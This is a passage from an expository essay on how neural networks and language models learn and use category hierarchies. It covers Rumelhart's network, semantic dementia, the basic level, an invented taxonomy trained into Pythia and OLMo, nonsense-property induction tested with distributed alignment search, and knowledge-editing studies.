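where $h_i$ is the hidden representation of item $i$, with components $\sqrt{a_\alpha}\,v^\alpha_i$. In the example, a new fact about canaries would at first extend fully to all four items. After the animal-plant split, it would still extend fully to salmon but only at 0.21 to roses and oaks. At the end of training the values are 0.37 for salmon and 0.14 for the plants. Children also become more selective with age about which animals share a new property. This spreading from canary to salmon is induction by similarity, and the formula contains no term for belonging to the same category.

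Saxe and colleagues also worked out when a category is distinct enough for a network to find it at all. To know which things are birds, one needs to know which properties matter, and to know that, one seems to need the birds first. The network finds both together, provided the category is coherent enough. Suppose $K_o$ of $N_o$ items tend to have $K_f$ of $N_f$ properties, each with probability $p$, and that every other pairing of an item with a property occurs with a lower probability $q$. The coherence is

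$$C = \frac{(p-q)^2}{q(1-q)} \cdot \frac{K_o K_f}{\sqrt{N_o N_f}}$$

and the network learns nothing about the category unless $C$ is above 1. If the first factor is 1, then 40 items that share 40 properties give a coherence of about 1.26 in a world of 1,000 items and 1,600 properties, just enough for learning. Things that are red and can't swim form a perfectly definite category, but few other properties go with being one, so a network has little reason to find it.

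### Infants and a man called J.L.

Frank Keil had described a similar progression from broad to fine in children's concepts, and this match first drew McClelland to Rumelhart's network as a theory of people. The supporting evidence comes largely from infants who can't yet speak, because older children learn names for things in a different order. Rogers and McClelland also predict that infants should separate animals from plants early, since many properties distinguish them, but not toys from tools, since few do. This prediction distinguishes the theory from a general preference for broad categories.

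Semantic dementia provides more detailed evidence. In this disease, the front of the temporal lobes wastes away, and people gradually lose their knowledge of what words and objects mean. Hodges, Graham and Patterson (1995), in *Charting the progression in semantic dementia*, followed a patient they called J.L. for two years and asked him on four occasions to name the same 260 drawings. Rogers and McClelland reproduce his answers for the birds, including these:

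| Drawing | September 1991 | March 1992 | September 1992 | March 1993 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chicken | chicken | chicken | bird | animal |
| swan | swan | bird | bird | animal |
| eagle | duck | bird | bird | horse |
| peacock | duck | bird | cat | vehicle |
| penguin | duck | bird | cat | part of an animal |

J.L. first replaced specific names with "bird", and later replaced "bird" with "animal". In September 1992 he still called the eagle a bird, but not the peacock, the penguin or the ostrich, which are all unusual birds. This is the usual pattern in the disease. According to *Divergent effects of healthy ageing on semantic knowledge and control*, patients keep longest what they met often, what is typical and what many concepts share. At one stage J.L. called every land animal a cat, a dog or a horse.

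Even the broadest distinction, between living and manufactured things, eventually failed. In the first session, J.L. sometimes gave a name from the wrong category, but he never gave a living thing the name of a manufactured one, or the reverse. By the fourth, almost half of his wrong-category names were errors of this kind, as when he called the peacock a vehicle.

To imitate the disease, Rogers and McClelland added random noise to the connections from the item units to the representation layer. Here is how active three correct answers about the canary remained, averaged over 50 rounds of damage at each level:

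| Noise | Can sing | Has wings | Can move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 1.5 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| 3.0 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| 4.5 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.58 |

Noise moves the canary's representation. A slight shift takes it out of the small region where "sing" is the right answer, but it must move much further to leave the large region that all animals share.

Elizabeth Warrington had explained the same order of loss in 1975 as the decay of a hierarchy from the bottom up. That explanation works if each concept has its own route to the top of the hierarchy, but not for the 1969 network, where the only route from "canary" to "animal" passes through "bird". In that network, a patient who can no longer reach "bird" should be unable to reach "animal" as well.

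### The basic level

Adults shown a picture of a collie usually say "dog", not "animal" or "collie". Eleanor Rosch and her colleagues called this middle level the basic level, and reported in 1976 that people strongly prefer it. People are also quicker to check whether something belongs to a category at this level, and children learn its names first. A model in which broad distinctions come first and survive longest might seem to predict "animal" instead. Saxe and colleagues concede that in any simple hierarchy like the one they analysed, the broadest categories always have the largest singular values.

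Rogers and McClelland think how people talk explains much of this. They counted nouns in recorded conversations that two children, Adam and Sarah, had with their mothers. The most common basic names occurred more often than the general ones, which were rare apart from "animal". Of 40 specific names, such as "robin" and "oak", only three occurred. Rosch had rejected frequency as an explanation because some general names were more common than basic ones, but her counts came from written documents, which are a poor guide to what a two-year-old hears.

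They then trained a larger network on 21 items, with basic names three times as frequent as the others. It learned to call an oak a tree before it could call it an oak or a plant. Its representations still separated broad categories before finer ones, and when damaged, it still lost the general names last. The order in which a network learns names can therefore differ from the order in which it learns distinctions.

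With all names equally frequent, the advantage of the basic level was slight and had practically vanished after about 2,000 passes. The remaining advantage depended on typicality. The network learned "bird" before "sparrow" for the sparrow, but "penguin" before "bird" for the penguin, and for several hundred passes it labeled every bird except the penguin as a bird. Frequency can't fully explain the basic-level advantage in people, though, because in experiments with artificial categories they often learn the basic level first even when all the names are equally frequent. Saxe and colleagues found a structure that gives the middle level larger singular values. In it, the middle categories differ more from each other than in a simple hierarchy, so that being a bird counts against having the properties of fish.

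A later version of the theory made the riskier prediction that people who have to answer early enough should do better at identifying a canary as an animal than as a bird. Close and Pothos (2012) explain the reasoning in *Object Categorization*. As the representation of a canary builds up, it enters the large region for animals before it reaches the smaller one for birds, so "animal" starts to become active first. But birds are tightly grouped and far from other groups, so once "bird" starts to become active, it rises faster and overtakes "animal".

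Rogers and Patterson (2007), in *Object categorization*, confirmed the normal advantage for "dog" over "animal" in healthy people, but found that it reversed when people had to answer very fast. It also reversed in patients with damaged conceptual knowledge, who classified objects more accurately at the general level. A theory in which people first recognise a dog and then look up that dogs are animals predicts neither reversal.

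These results don't prove that people store knowledge as the network does, because Close and Pothos obtained the same pattern from a model with no connections or learning. Their model measures how much a set of categories shortens the description of which items are more alike than others. Both models depend on similarity, so their success supports the role of similarity more than any particular way of learning it.

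### Tidy data and explicit reasoning

All of these networks learned from clean lists of properties written by hand. Rogers and McClelland argue that the labels don't matter, because only the pattern of which properties go together affects learning. If a critic objects that infants don't notice skin, "has skin" can be renamed "has eyes" without changing the results. This answers objections to the choice of properties, but not to the bigger assumption that a learner already receives the world divided into properties. Gureckis addresses that assumption in *Extending the Rogers and McClelland Model of Semantic Cognition* by training a version of the model on raw pixels, which reproduced several of the original results.

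The mathematics covers less than the simulations. Saxe and colleagues say that a linear network hardly addresses most of semantic cognition, such as answers that depend on context and keeping track of who did what to whom. But Rumelhart's network is nonlinear and its representations separated in the same order, so at least the order doesn't depend on assuming linearity.

Explicit reasoning is harder to explain with Rumelhart's network, which has no mechanism for combining statements step by step. Rogers and McClelland claim that many everyday inferences need no reasoning. In their example, we know that Socrates will die of the hemlock because his mortality is implicit in how we represent him. This is plausible for Socrates, but people who memorised "all PIMs are BOTs" and similar sentences by rote could still combine them step by step, even though they had no properties on which to base a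 similarity.

Part of the reply is that the network models only one of two memory systems. To learn a single new fact quickly, the network would have to make large changes to connections that also encode thousands of old facts, which would ruin many of them. Rogers and McClelland therefore assign new facts to a second, fast system in and around the hippocampus, deep in the temporal lobe. Evidence from patients supports this division, since people with hippocampal damage keep their general knowledge but can hardly learn new facts, while people with semantic dementia can still store new information quickly. The second system could hold the sentences about PIMs and BOTs, but we would still need a theory of how people reason from them.

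### Choosing a tree or absorbing one

Charles Kemp and Joshua Tenenbaum developed a rival approach in which the learner does have an explicit structure. They treat the learner as a statistician who considers many possible structures, such as trees, rings and chains, and rates each one by Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{structure} \mid \text{data}) \propto P(\text{data} \mid \text{structure})\,P(\text{structure})$$

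The first term on the right is higher for structures in which neighbours share properties, and the second is lower for complicated structures. For animals, the highest-scoring structure is usually a tree, and the learner then predicts that new properties will follow its branches. The learner can arrive at a tree from fairly little data, and its choice of structure is explicit. However, the theorist has to supply the possible structures in advance, and the theory doesn't specify how a brain would search through them.

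Saxe and colleagues show that the two approaches are more similar than they appear. They generated properties from a tree and calculated what their network would learn. Each of the network's modes corresponded to a branch of the tree. When they generated the properties from a ring, the modes were waves around the ring. The network could also learn structures that cut across each other, such as sex and species, at the same time. It therefore learns a tree structure when the data contain one, but it never represents the claim that the data form a tree.

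Saxe and colleagues also proved that two networks that learn the same data from small random weights end up with the same similarities between items, even if no unit in one matches a unit in the other. This isn't guaranteed if the initial weights are large. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, found something comparable in 23 language models, which learn from text instead of property lists and had between 0.4 billion and 32 billion weights. They put about 300 words into the same sentences and compared the similarities between words in one model with those in another. The similarities agreed well beyond chance, and counts of which words occur together didn't fully explain the agreement.

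That study examined only finished models, though, so it could not show whether broad distinctions appear before fine ones during training. A test would have to compare copies of a model saved at many points in training. With ordinary text, the result would be hard to interpret because "animal" and "canary" differ in frequency as well as generality. An invented taxonomy avoids this problem because the experimenter decides how often each creature and property appears.

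## An invented taxonomy trained into language models

Sobotka and colleagues built a taxonomy of this kind and added it to the training of two families of open language models, Pythia (70 million to 2.8 billion parameters) and OLMo 2 (1 billion or 7 billion). Parameters are the adjustable numbers in which a model stores what it learns. The developers of both families published copies saved at many points in training. Sobotka and colleagues took a partly trained copy, continued its training on the text that came next in the original run, and mixed in sentences about eight invented entities.

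The entities sit at the ends of a tree that branches in two at each of three levels. A program that generates pronounceable non-words supplied the names and properties, so a typical sentence is "bisder chubbles bragely". The tree exists only in the pattern of shared properties, where each letter below stands for two properties:

| Entity | Shared by all eight | Shared by four | Shared by two | Its own |
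|---|---|---|---|---|
| bisder | A | B | D | probe |
| ruper | A | B | D | none |
| third | A | B | E | control 1 |
| fourth | A | B | E | control 2 |
| fifth | A | C | F | control 3 |
| sixth | A | C | F | control 4 |
| seventh | A | C | G | control 5 |
| eighth | A | C | G | control 6 |

Bisder shares six properties with ruper, four with the third entity and two with the fifth. It differs from ruper only in the probe, an extra property that appears in training with bisder alone. The test is whether a model then predicts that ruper has the probe too.

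The invented sentences came in 30 wordings and made up about 2 to 4 per cent of the training text for 5,000 steps. The test used 12 wordings, ten of them new to the models, so a model couldn't succeed just by completing a familiar sentence.

### Induction advantage

The probability of the probe after "ruper" means little by itself, because every invented property becomes more probable as a model learns that such sentences occur. Sobotka and colleagues therefore compare it with the six control properties, which belong to entities outside the pair. For one wording, the induction advantage is

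$$\log p(\text{probe} \mid \text{ruper}) - \frac{1}{6}\sum_{i=1}^{6} \log p(\text{control}_i \mid \text{ruper})$$

and the final score is the average over all 12 wordings. Each property consists of a verb and an adverb. The test supplies the verb and scores only the adverb, and all the adverbs have the same number of tokens, so none has an advantage from being shorter.

Suppose a model gives the probe a probability of 0.20, the first two controls 0.05 each and the other four 0.02 each. The natural logarithms are −1.61, −3.00 and −3.91. The controls average

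$$\frac{2(-3.00) + 4(-3.91)}{6} \approx -3.61$$

so the induction advantage is −1.61 + 3.61 = 2.0. The model favours the probe over a typical control by a factor of $e^{2.0}$, or about 7. A score of zero would mean no preference.

The score would still be 2.0 if the two higher values belonged to the seventh and eighth entities instead of the third and fourth. A positive induction advantage therefore shows that a model treats bisder and ruper as a pair, but it isn't evidence that the model has learned the upper levels of the tree.

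### Transfer within pairs

In both Pythia 160M and OLMo 2 1B, the probe was most probable for bisder, which had it in training. It was less probable for ruper, but still well above the controls. When Sobotka and colleagues removed only the shared properties from the training text, that difference disappeared, so the models had linked bisder with ruper because of those properties rather than something else, such as the spelling of their names.

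The evidence for the upper levels comes from the models' representations. The cosine similarity between two entities was higher when they shared a deeper category, as the theory of deep linear networks predicts. Clustering recovered the whole tree in OLMo 2 1B and nearly all of it in Pythia 160M. The clustering program could only return a balanced tree, because it joined all the items into pairs, then joined the pairs, and so on. But eight items can form 315 such trees, so a perfect match is unlikely to be luck.

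A model can hold such structure without using it. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) gave open models long sequences of unrelated words, produced by a random walk around a hidden grid. The models' representations of the words took on the layout of the grid. But when the task was to apply a rule such as "two steps down", the models reached only about 40 per cent accuracy on the smaller grid. Some exceeded 75 per cent when the prompt stated each word's coordinates, which shows that those models could apply the rule. Lepori and colleagues call this learned but unused structure "inert".

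The models trained on the invented taxonomy did transfer properties, so their tree-like representations may well have contributed to the transfer. Sobotka and colleagues didn't test this directly by altering the representations and checking whether the transfer changed.

### More training helps, until the sentences stop

Models that had already been trained on more ordinary text transferred the probe more strongly. Sobotka and colleagues introduced the taxonomy to copies of Pythia 160M saved at various points up to step 143,000, and to copies of OLMo 2 1B saved up to step 1.9 million. They used the same learning rate for every copy of a model. With a few exceptions, later copies had a higher induction advantage.

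By contrast, an earlier study of single facts, *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2024), found that training on more data did not significantly improve a model's ability to acquire and keep facts. Both results could be right if ordinary text mainly improves how well a model generalises from facts rather than how well it retains them.

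The invented taxonomy did not last. Once the sentences about it stopped, the memorised facts and the transfer both decayed within a few hundred steps of ordinary training. Because the facts decayed too, this doesn't show that the taxonomy was more fragile than the facts it depended on.

### Why larger models transferred less

When trained on the same amount of invented text, larger models had a lower induction advantage. Pythia 70M transferred more than Pythia 2.8B, and OLMo 2 1B more than OLMo 2 7B. The trend is clearest between the smallest and largest models.

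Sobotka and colleagues suggest that larger models memorise each fact so quickly that they have little to gain from representing what the entities share. Smaller models memorise more slowly, so they reduce their errors sooner by treating similar entities alike. If so, larger models should memorise faster and generalise more slowly, as the Pythia models did. But the fact that both trends follow model size doesn't show that faster memorisation causes slower generalisation. Each model in this comparison also kept the learning rate of its original training run, so size may not have been the only difference.

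Limited capacity can't explain why small models generalise here. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) found in *How much do language models memorize?* that models memorise text until their capacity is full and only then begin to replace memorised details with general patterns. They estimated the capacity of GPT-style models at about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, the smallest Pythia could hold about 250 million bits, while the invented taxonomy has only 55 facts. Ordinary text takes up much of that capacity, but 55 more facts would hardly matter. Cognitive economy wouldn't save much either, since a hierarchy would need 14 property entries and 14 is-a links, compared with 48 entries for storing the shared properties separately.

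Speed is a more plausible explanation, and an experiment on arithmetic gives it some support. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained small transformers on division in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as on a clock. Small models solved new problems as soon as they had learned the training problems, even when they had enough capacity to memorise the whole training set. Larger models memorised the training problems first and solved new ones later.

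Song and Ye also measured how long it took models to memorise random answers, which have no pattern to find. The time in epochs, or passes through the data, was roughly

$$T_{\text{mem}} \approx 12\,e^{11.1 f}$$

where $f$ is the share of the model's capacity that the answers would fill. Answers that fill half the capacity take about 3,100 epochs to memorise, but answers that fill a tenth take only about 37. As models grew, memorising sped up more than generalising did. This explains why larger models would memorise first, but not why they would transfer less at the end of training.

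Another possible explanation is the training text, which pairs the probe with bisder thousands of times and never with ruper. A model that learns the text thoroughly should therefore stop predicting that ruper has it. The deep linear network similarly predicts for a while that salmon can fly, then learns that they can't. Larger models may get through this stage faster.

A longer or shorter training period might therefore change the comparison. In *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning*, Wang, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained models on a large set of linked facts and tested them on missing facts that followed from the rest. Past a certain size, larger models did no better, and with prolonged training they could do worse, but they could match the best score if training stopped at the right time. Sobotka and colleagues acknowledge that larger models may need more exposure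 to the taxonomy before they group the entities.

Larger models can also be better at learning rare facts. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) mixed new tasks into the training of OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. Only the larger models learned the tasks that were both rare and complex. In a simpler setting, small models briefly learned a rare task but forgot it before the next example. The invented taxonomy appeared in every batch, far more often than a rare fact would in ordinary text. When its sentences were sparser, the models in Sobotka and colleagues' preliminary experiments failed to memorise even the facts they had been given. Larger models might therefore have an advantage if the taxonomy appeared only occasionally.

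The proposed explanation resembles the argument that people store facts redundantly because storing them takes few resources. Lenat, Hayes-Roth and Klahr (1979) made the same argument about computer programs in *Cognitive Economy in Artificial Intelligence Systems*. A program can infer that a dog is an animal because a dog is a mammal and a mammal is an animal, but they thought storing one extra link would take fewer resources than repeating the inference. They therefore used "cognitive economy" to mean efficient performance, not minimal storage.

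The outcomes are similar, but there is no evidence of a shared mechanism. Storing an extra link saves a person or a program time when answering, but a transformer runs through the same layers either way. If Sobotka and colleagues are right, larger models end up memorising because it reduces errors quickly during training.

### Regrouping the entities

Categories sometimes change, so Sobotka and colleagues also trained models on one taxonomy and then on another that put the same names into different groups. The models gradually lost the first grouping. They learned the second less well than models that had started from the same saved copy and seen only the second taxonomy. Sobotka and colleagues attribute this to traces of the old categories. But the comparison doesn't quite isolate the conflict between groupings, because any earlier facts about the same names might interfere. A first taxonomy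 with the same groups as the second but different properties would help separate these explanations.

A prompt changed the models' groupings more easily. In these experiments, Pythia 1B and OLMo 2 1B learned only the shared properties in training, and the probe and controls first appeared in the prompt. After a few examples, the models extended the probe along the trained tree. Sobotka and colleagues then wrote prompts that contradicted the tree. If training had grouped one entity with a second, the properties in the prompt grouped it with a third. With more examples, the models began to extend the probe to the third entity more than to the second.

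The trained taxonomy may have remained in the model despite the prompt. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, gave Llama 3.1 8B examples that arranged the days of the week in a new circular order. With enough examples, the model followed the new order well, but the two main dimensions of its representations still showed the ordinary week. The new circle appeared only in the next two. Llama had also learned the ordinary week from far more text than the 5,000 training steps provided for the eight non-words. Knowledge about real birds may therefore be harder to override with a prompt than the invented taxonomy.

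### From siblings to named categories

Unlike a real taxonomy, the invented tree is tiny and perfectly balanced. It also has no exceptions like the penguin, so the experiments can't show whether a model learns defaults. Sobotka and colleagues expect a larger or noisier taxonomy to weaken the effect without reversing it, but they haven't tested this.

The test covers only siblings, so it doesn't measure inheritance. Sobotka and colleagues argue that their method could easily include category names, because a label such as "is an animal" is formally just another shared property, as it is in Rumelhart's network. But a case like the muffelet requires inheritance from a category name alone.

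Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) ran a test of this kind in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They took a real hierarchy of 110 categories, replaced its words with nonsense, and wrote 2,200 short articles about it. They either trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024, on the articles or put them in its prompt. Some questions required the model to combine two facts. For example, it had to conclude from "gruds are abmes" and "abmes are rony" that gruds are rony. The wrong options were properties of other things in the hierarchy, so the model couldn't find the answer just by picking a familiar word. It did better on these questions with the articles in its prompt than after training on them.

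For some categories, the articles named only the category directly above, so the model had no other properties to compare. Questions about these categories remained very difficult, and putting the articles in the prompt hardly helped. Rumelhart's network passed a similar test with the sparrow, but only with a separate search procedure.

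## Nonsense properties in language models: category or similarity?

Inheritance from a category name is easier to test with categories that a model already knows. Sobotka and colleagues had to train their models on invented creatures, but Rodriguez and colleagues kept real categories and invented only the property. They could then ask the models whether corgis are daxable, given that dogs are, without teaching them anything first.

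Kanishka Misra, Julia Rayz and Allyson Ettinger had already tried something similar in *COMPS* (2022). They told models that a "wug" was some familiar animal and checked whether the models favoured that animal's properties for the wug. Models often did so in simple cases. When the text also introduced a second invented creature of a different kind, accuracy fell to about chance. A model can evidently favour the right property because a familiar animal's name is nearby, without attaching the property to the wug.

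### Shovels, hoses, spears and ham

Rodriguez and colleagues started with 2,016 pairs, each made up of one of 44 general categories and a true member. For each category they added an equal number of non-members, which brought the total to 4,032 pairs. Half of the non-members were the most similar things outside the category, and half were the least similar.

They measured similarity in two ways. One measure came from people who saw three things, such as a crow, a sparrow and a ship, and picked the odd one out. A category's position on this measure is the average of its members' positions. On this measure, a bee (0.92) is closer to "bird" than a penguin is (0.82), so the pairs include conflicts between category and similarity, which Sloman's experiments on people left out. The other measure came from text, with a separate vector for each sense of a word.

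These are four answers from Gemma 2 9B, the largest of the four models. The last column gives the probability of "Yes" relative to "No":

| Garden tools are daxable. Are these? | Member | Similarity (human-based) | "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| shovel | yes | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| hose | yes | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| spear | no | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| ham | no | 0.13 | 0.01 |

Neither this kind of similarity nor category membership alone explains the model's answers. The hose gets a higher score than the spear despite being less similar to garden tools, but the model still ranks "Yes" above "No" for the spear, which isn't a garden tool.

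The other models were Gemma 2 2B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, all tuned to follow instructions. The models' answers followed category membership for 79 to 85 per cent of the pairs chosen with the human-based measure and 84 to 90 per cent of those chosen with the text-based one. They also mostly answered "No" when the property changed between the premise and the question, such as when asked whether robins have feps given that birds are daxable.

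The models' tendency to answer yes also rose with similarity, with correlations of 0.59 to 0.68 for the human-based measure and 0.26 to 0.42 for the text-based one. Some of this must come from category membership, because a category's position is the average of its members' positions and so tends to be near them. But membership can't explain all of it, because on average the tendency was stronger for more similar items even among members alone and among non-members alone.

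A perfect reasoner might still use similarity here. "Birds are daxable" doesn't mean that *all* birds are, so someone could reasonably treat it as a default and doubt it more for penguins than for robins. *Bears, all bears, and some bears* (Padmanabhan, Song and Misra, 2026) found that newer models distinguish between "birds" and "all birds" in statements like this. It tested ten models that take both pictures and text, and kept the two that could reliably recognise the animals and objects and also understood "all" and "some". These two, Qwen3-VL 4B and 8B, were most likely to extend a new property to a particular bear after reading that all bears have it, less likely after "bears have it", and least likely after "some bears have it". Children and adults show the same order. Repeating the daxable questions with "all" would show how much of the similarity effect comes from the models allowing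 for exceptions.

The models were less sensitive to the direction of the inference. If robins are daxable, it doesn't follow that birds are. Yet when Rodriguez and colleagues swapped the two nouns in true category pairs, the models changed from "Yes" to "No" only 24 to 49 per cent of the time. People also generalise from robins to birds, so the remaining "Yes" answers aren't necessarily errors, but they suggest that the models often respond to the relation between the two categories, regardless of which contains the other. The result also depends on wording, as a different prompt raised the figure for Gemma 2 2B from 24 to 55 per cent.

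### Copying a judgment between prompts

To see what produces these answers, Rodriguez and colleagues used distributed alignment search, which Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. The method starts from a hypothesis about the steps of a computation. Rodriguez and colleagues hypothesized that the model computes whether B is a kind of A and whether the two properties match, and answers "Yes" only if both are true. They then tested whether some part of the model's representation holds the first result.

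A base prompt asks about birds and orchids, so the model should answer "No", and a source prompt asks about birds and robins, so it should answer "Yes". The experimenter runs both prompts and records the vectors at the same layer and word position, then copies part of the source vector into the base vector and lets the base run continue. If the copied part holds the result of the membership check, the model should now answer "Yes" about the orchids.

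The result might not sit in any particular neurons, so the method looks for it in a rotated version of the vector:

$$h' = R^{\top}\big(D\,R\,h_{\text{source}} + (I - D)\,R\,h_{\text{base}}\big)$$

Here $R$ is the rotation, $D$ keeps the coordinates to be copied and sets the rest to zero, $I$ leaves a vector unchanged, and $R^{\top}$ rotates the result back. Suppose a vector has two numbers, and membership corresponds to their sum. The base is (−1, −3), with a sum of −4 and a difference of 2, and the source is (5, 1), with a sum of 6 and a difference of 4. Copying only the sum gives a vector with a sum of 6 and a difference of 2, which is (4, 2). Both numbers have changed, but the vector keeps the base's difference, which is unrelated to the sum.

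Without changing the model, a training procedure searches for the rotation that makes the swaps produce the predicted answers most often. Rodriguez and colleagues used a version that also learned how many coordinates to copy. They trained it on 3,000 questions and tested it on about 1,000 others. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that produce the predicted answer.

Swaps at the premise category worked poorly, as expected, because the model has not yet processed the second noun at that point. Swaps around the end of the second noun worked well, at layer 10 in Mistral and layers 10 to 20 in Gemma 2 9B. A flexible enough method might find such an effect anywhere, so Rodriguez and colleagues also trained the method to produce the unrelated words "chart" and "view" instead of "Yes" and "No". It always did worse on this control task.

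They then tested the same rotations on the conflicting pairs alone, meaning members with low similarity and non-members with high similarity. These are the results for the human-based measure:

| Model | Own accuracy, no swap | Swaps, all kinds of pair | Swaps, conflicting pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
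| Gemma 2 9B | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.67 |

With the text-based measure, accuracy fell by only three to five percentage points.

### Entangled, or badly isolated?

Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that membership and similarity are "fundamentally entangled" in the models. But a model could have separate directions for membership and similarity, and the search could have found a mixture of the two. Similarity and membership agreed in about two thirds of the training questions for the human-based measure, so a mixture would have done fairly well in training and then failed on the conflicting pairs. If the model relied only on a separate membership direction, that direction should have done better than the mixture, so the drop on the conflicting pairs is some evidence that the model does not work this way.

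The models' own mistakes may explain part of the drop. Rodriguez and colleagues tested the swaps on nearly all the pairs, including ones that the models got wrong, and a swap can only copy the judgment the model has made. If the model treats a spear as a garden tool, a perfect swap gives "Yes" where membership predicts "No", and counts as a failure. For every kind of pair, the swaps were about as accurate as the models were without them. On this explanation, similarity still influences the models' judgments, but the drop would no longer show that the search had found a mixed direction.

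*Parasite Features* (2026) raises a more general worry about the method by showing that it can join two unrelated directions, one that separates the inputs and another that changes the output. Sutter, Yao and colleagues used it to make the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural, a rule that English doesn't have and that there was no reason to expect in the model. This took a slightly more flexible transformation than a rotation, but they proved that rotations can do the same under stricter conditions. The method could similarly create a spurious link between similarity and the ordinary "Yes" direction, and the control with "chart" and "view" wouldn't rule this out.

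Rotations can also miss variables that a model uses. Sutter and colleagues note that Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with over 99 per cent accuracy, yet earlier researchers found no rotation that isolated whether the model carries a one. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) reports that much more flexible transformations fit almost perfectly even in models that can't do the task, so they don't solve the problem.

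The behavioural finding is solid, and the claim about entangled representations is plausible but unproven. Training the rotation only on conflicting pairs that the model answers correctly would help to test that claim. Similarity would then point to the wrong answer every time, so high accuracy on new pairs of this kind would suggest that membership can be separated from similarity. The reversed questions already hint at something beyond similarity. In Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B, swaps at the second noun that had turned "No" into "Yes" did so in at most 16 per cent of cases once the nouns were in the opposite order. The cosine between two vectors doesn't depend on their order, so it can't account for that difference.

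### Hierarchies with nothing to compare

Similarity can't help a model if all the categories are invented. In *DERELAB*, Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026) described hierarchies of made-up categories in the prompt and then added facts one at a time. Some facts blocked a property from passing below a certain category, as "penguins don't fly" stops flight from passing from birds to penguins. After each fact, they asked the model whether a particular member had the property.

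GPT-5.1 answered 93 and 97 per cent of the questions correctly on two types of small hierarchy, and 71 and 80 per cent on larger ones. When it had accepted that a member had the property, it was 25 percentage points less accurate when a new fact defeated this conclusion than when one supported it. GPT-5-mini, which reasons before it answers, answered correctly after every supporting fact and 99.7 per cent of the defeating ones. Letting Qwen3-32B reason first reduced its accuracy gap between supporting and defeating facts from 30 points to 7.

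Models can therefore follow is-a links and apply exceptions when they are given the links, especially if they can work through the steps. The students who learned pairs of nonsense names by rote could also follow links, but that didn't show how they stored what they knew about canaries.

### Changing a category from the inside

Under cognitive economy, changing the property "breathes" stored at "animal" should also change the answer for canaries. Researchers can try something similar in a language model by editing its weights to replace one fact with another. They mostly do this to correct outdated facts, but an edit's side effects are also evidence about how the model organises facts.

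*TAXI* (Powell, Gerych and Hartvigsen, 2024) edited Llama 2 7B to change the category of a member, for instance by making a cobra a kind of dog, and then tested whether the model's answers also changed, for instance to say that cobras bark. The 976 edits covered animals, plants, foods, drinks, vehicles and instruments. ROME, a method that changes weights in a small part of the network, installed the new category in 78 per cent of cases. But on properties that should have changed, the edited model's answers were right only 43 per cent of the time, compared with about 25 per cent for guessing. People who imagined the same changes were right 86 per cent of the time.

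The model's failures after editing are only weak evidence that it stores "hisses" or "barks" separately for each animal. Powell and colleagues also left the weights alone and began the question with "Imagine that a cobra was a kind of dog", which raised the score only to 47 per cent. The model was therefore poor at drawing the inference even when the new category was in the prompt.

Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Editing Conceptual Knowledge for Large Language Models*, edited the category itself. They gave each of 452 categories the definition of another and asked whether known examples still belonged, such as Victoria University Press in the category "publisher". After they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on the new definitions, it wrote definitions that GPT-4 judged close to the new ones for 366 categories, but fewer than 1 per cent of its judgments about the examples changed. The most successful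 method changed 36 per cent of these judgments.

The model was apparently not using its definitions to classify publishers. This is compatible with a stored hierarchy, because changing the properties stored at "publisher" would leave the is-a links to it in place. The examples should remain publishers and inherit the new properties. Neither experiment changes a property of the category and then checks whether its members change too, which is the most direct test of whether the model stores the property once.

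The nearest equivalent is RippleEdits, a 2024 benchmark by Roi Cohen and colleagues that covers people and places. It tests whether related facts change along with an edited one. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) gives an example in which the name of the musician Prince's sibling is edited. The model should then give the new name when asked for the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records, because Prince founded it. The question is connected to the edited fact through Prince, much as a question about canaries would be connected to a fact about birds through "bird".

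*SUIT* (2025) reports that three editing methods, tested over 100 edits, all scored zero on questions of this kind, although two of them passed every question that used another name for the same subject. The zeros may partly reflect a small number of questions of this kind. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) reports a broader average, in which typical methods correctly changed about 63 per cent of the related facts that should have changed. But they also changed about 65 per cent of the facts that should have stayed the same, so it's hard to take this as a sign that the edits spread along the right links.

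An edit could also fail to spread because the new fact was stored in the wrong place. Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, fine-tuned six models on new biomedical and academic facts. The models recalled at least 97 per cent of the facts, but answered only 5 to 18 per cent of the questions that required chaining two of them. Dai and colleagues then copied the model's representation of the first item from one layer to another while the model was answering. Accuracy rose to between 18 and 54 per cent, although the copying added no information.

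They chose the layers that worked best by checking which produced correct answers, so these figures are an upper limit. Even so, the models must have held some of the missing facts at layers where the rest of the computation couldn't use them. A model might chain facts about birds that it learned in its original training but fail to chain one that an editor has just added.

### Two facts in one pass

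To infer "canaries have wings" by inheritance without writing out any steps, a model has to retrieve "bird" and then use it to retrieve "wings" within one pass through its layers. The first retrieval must finish at an earlier layer than the second, because information can't go back to an earlier layer during that pass.

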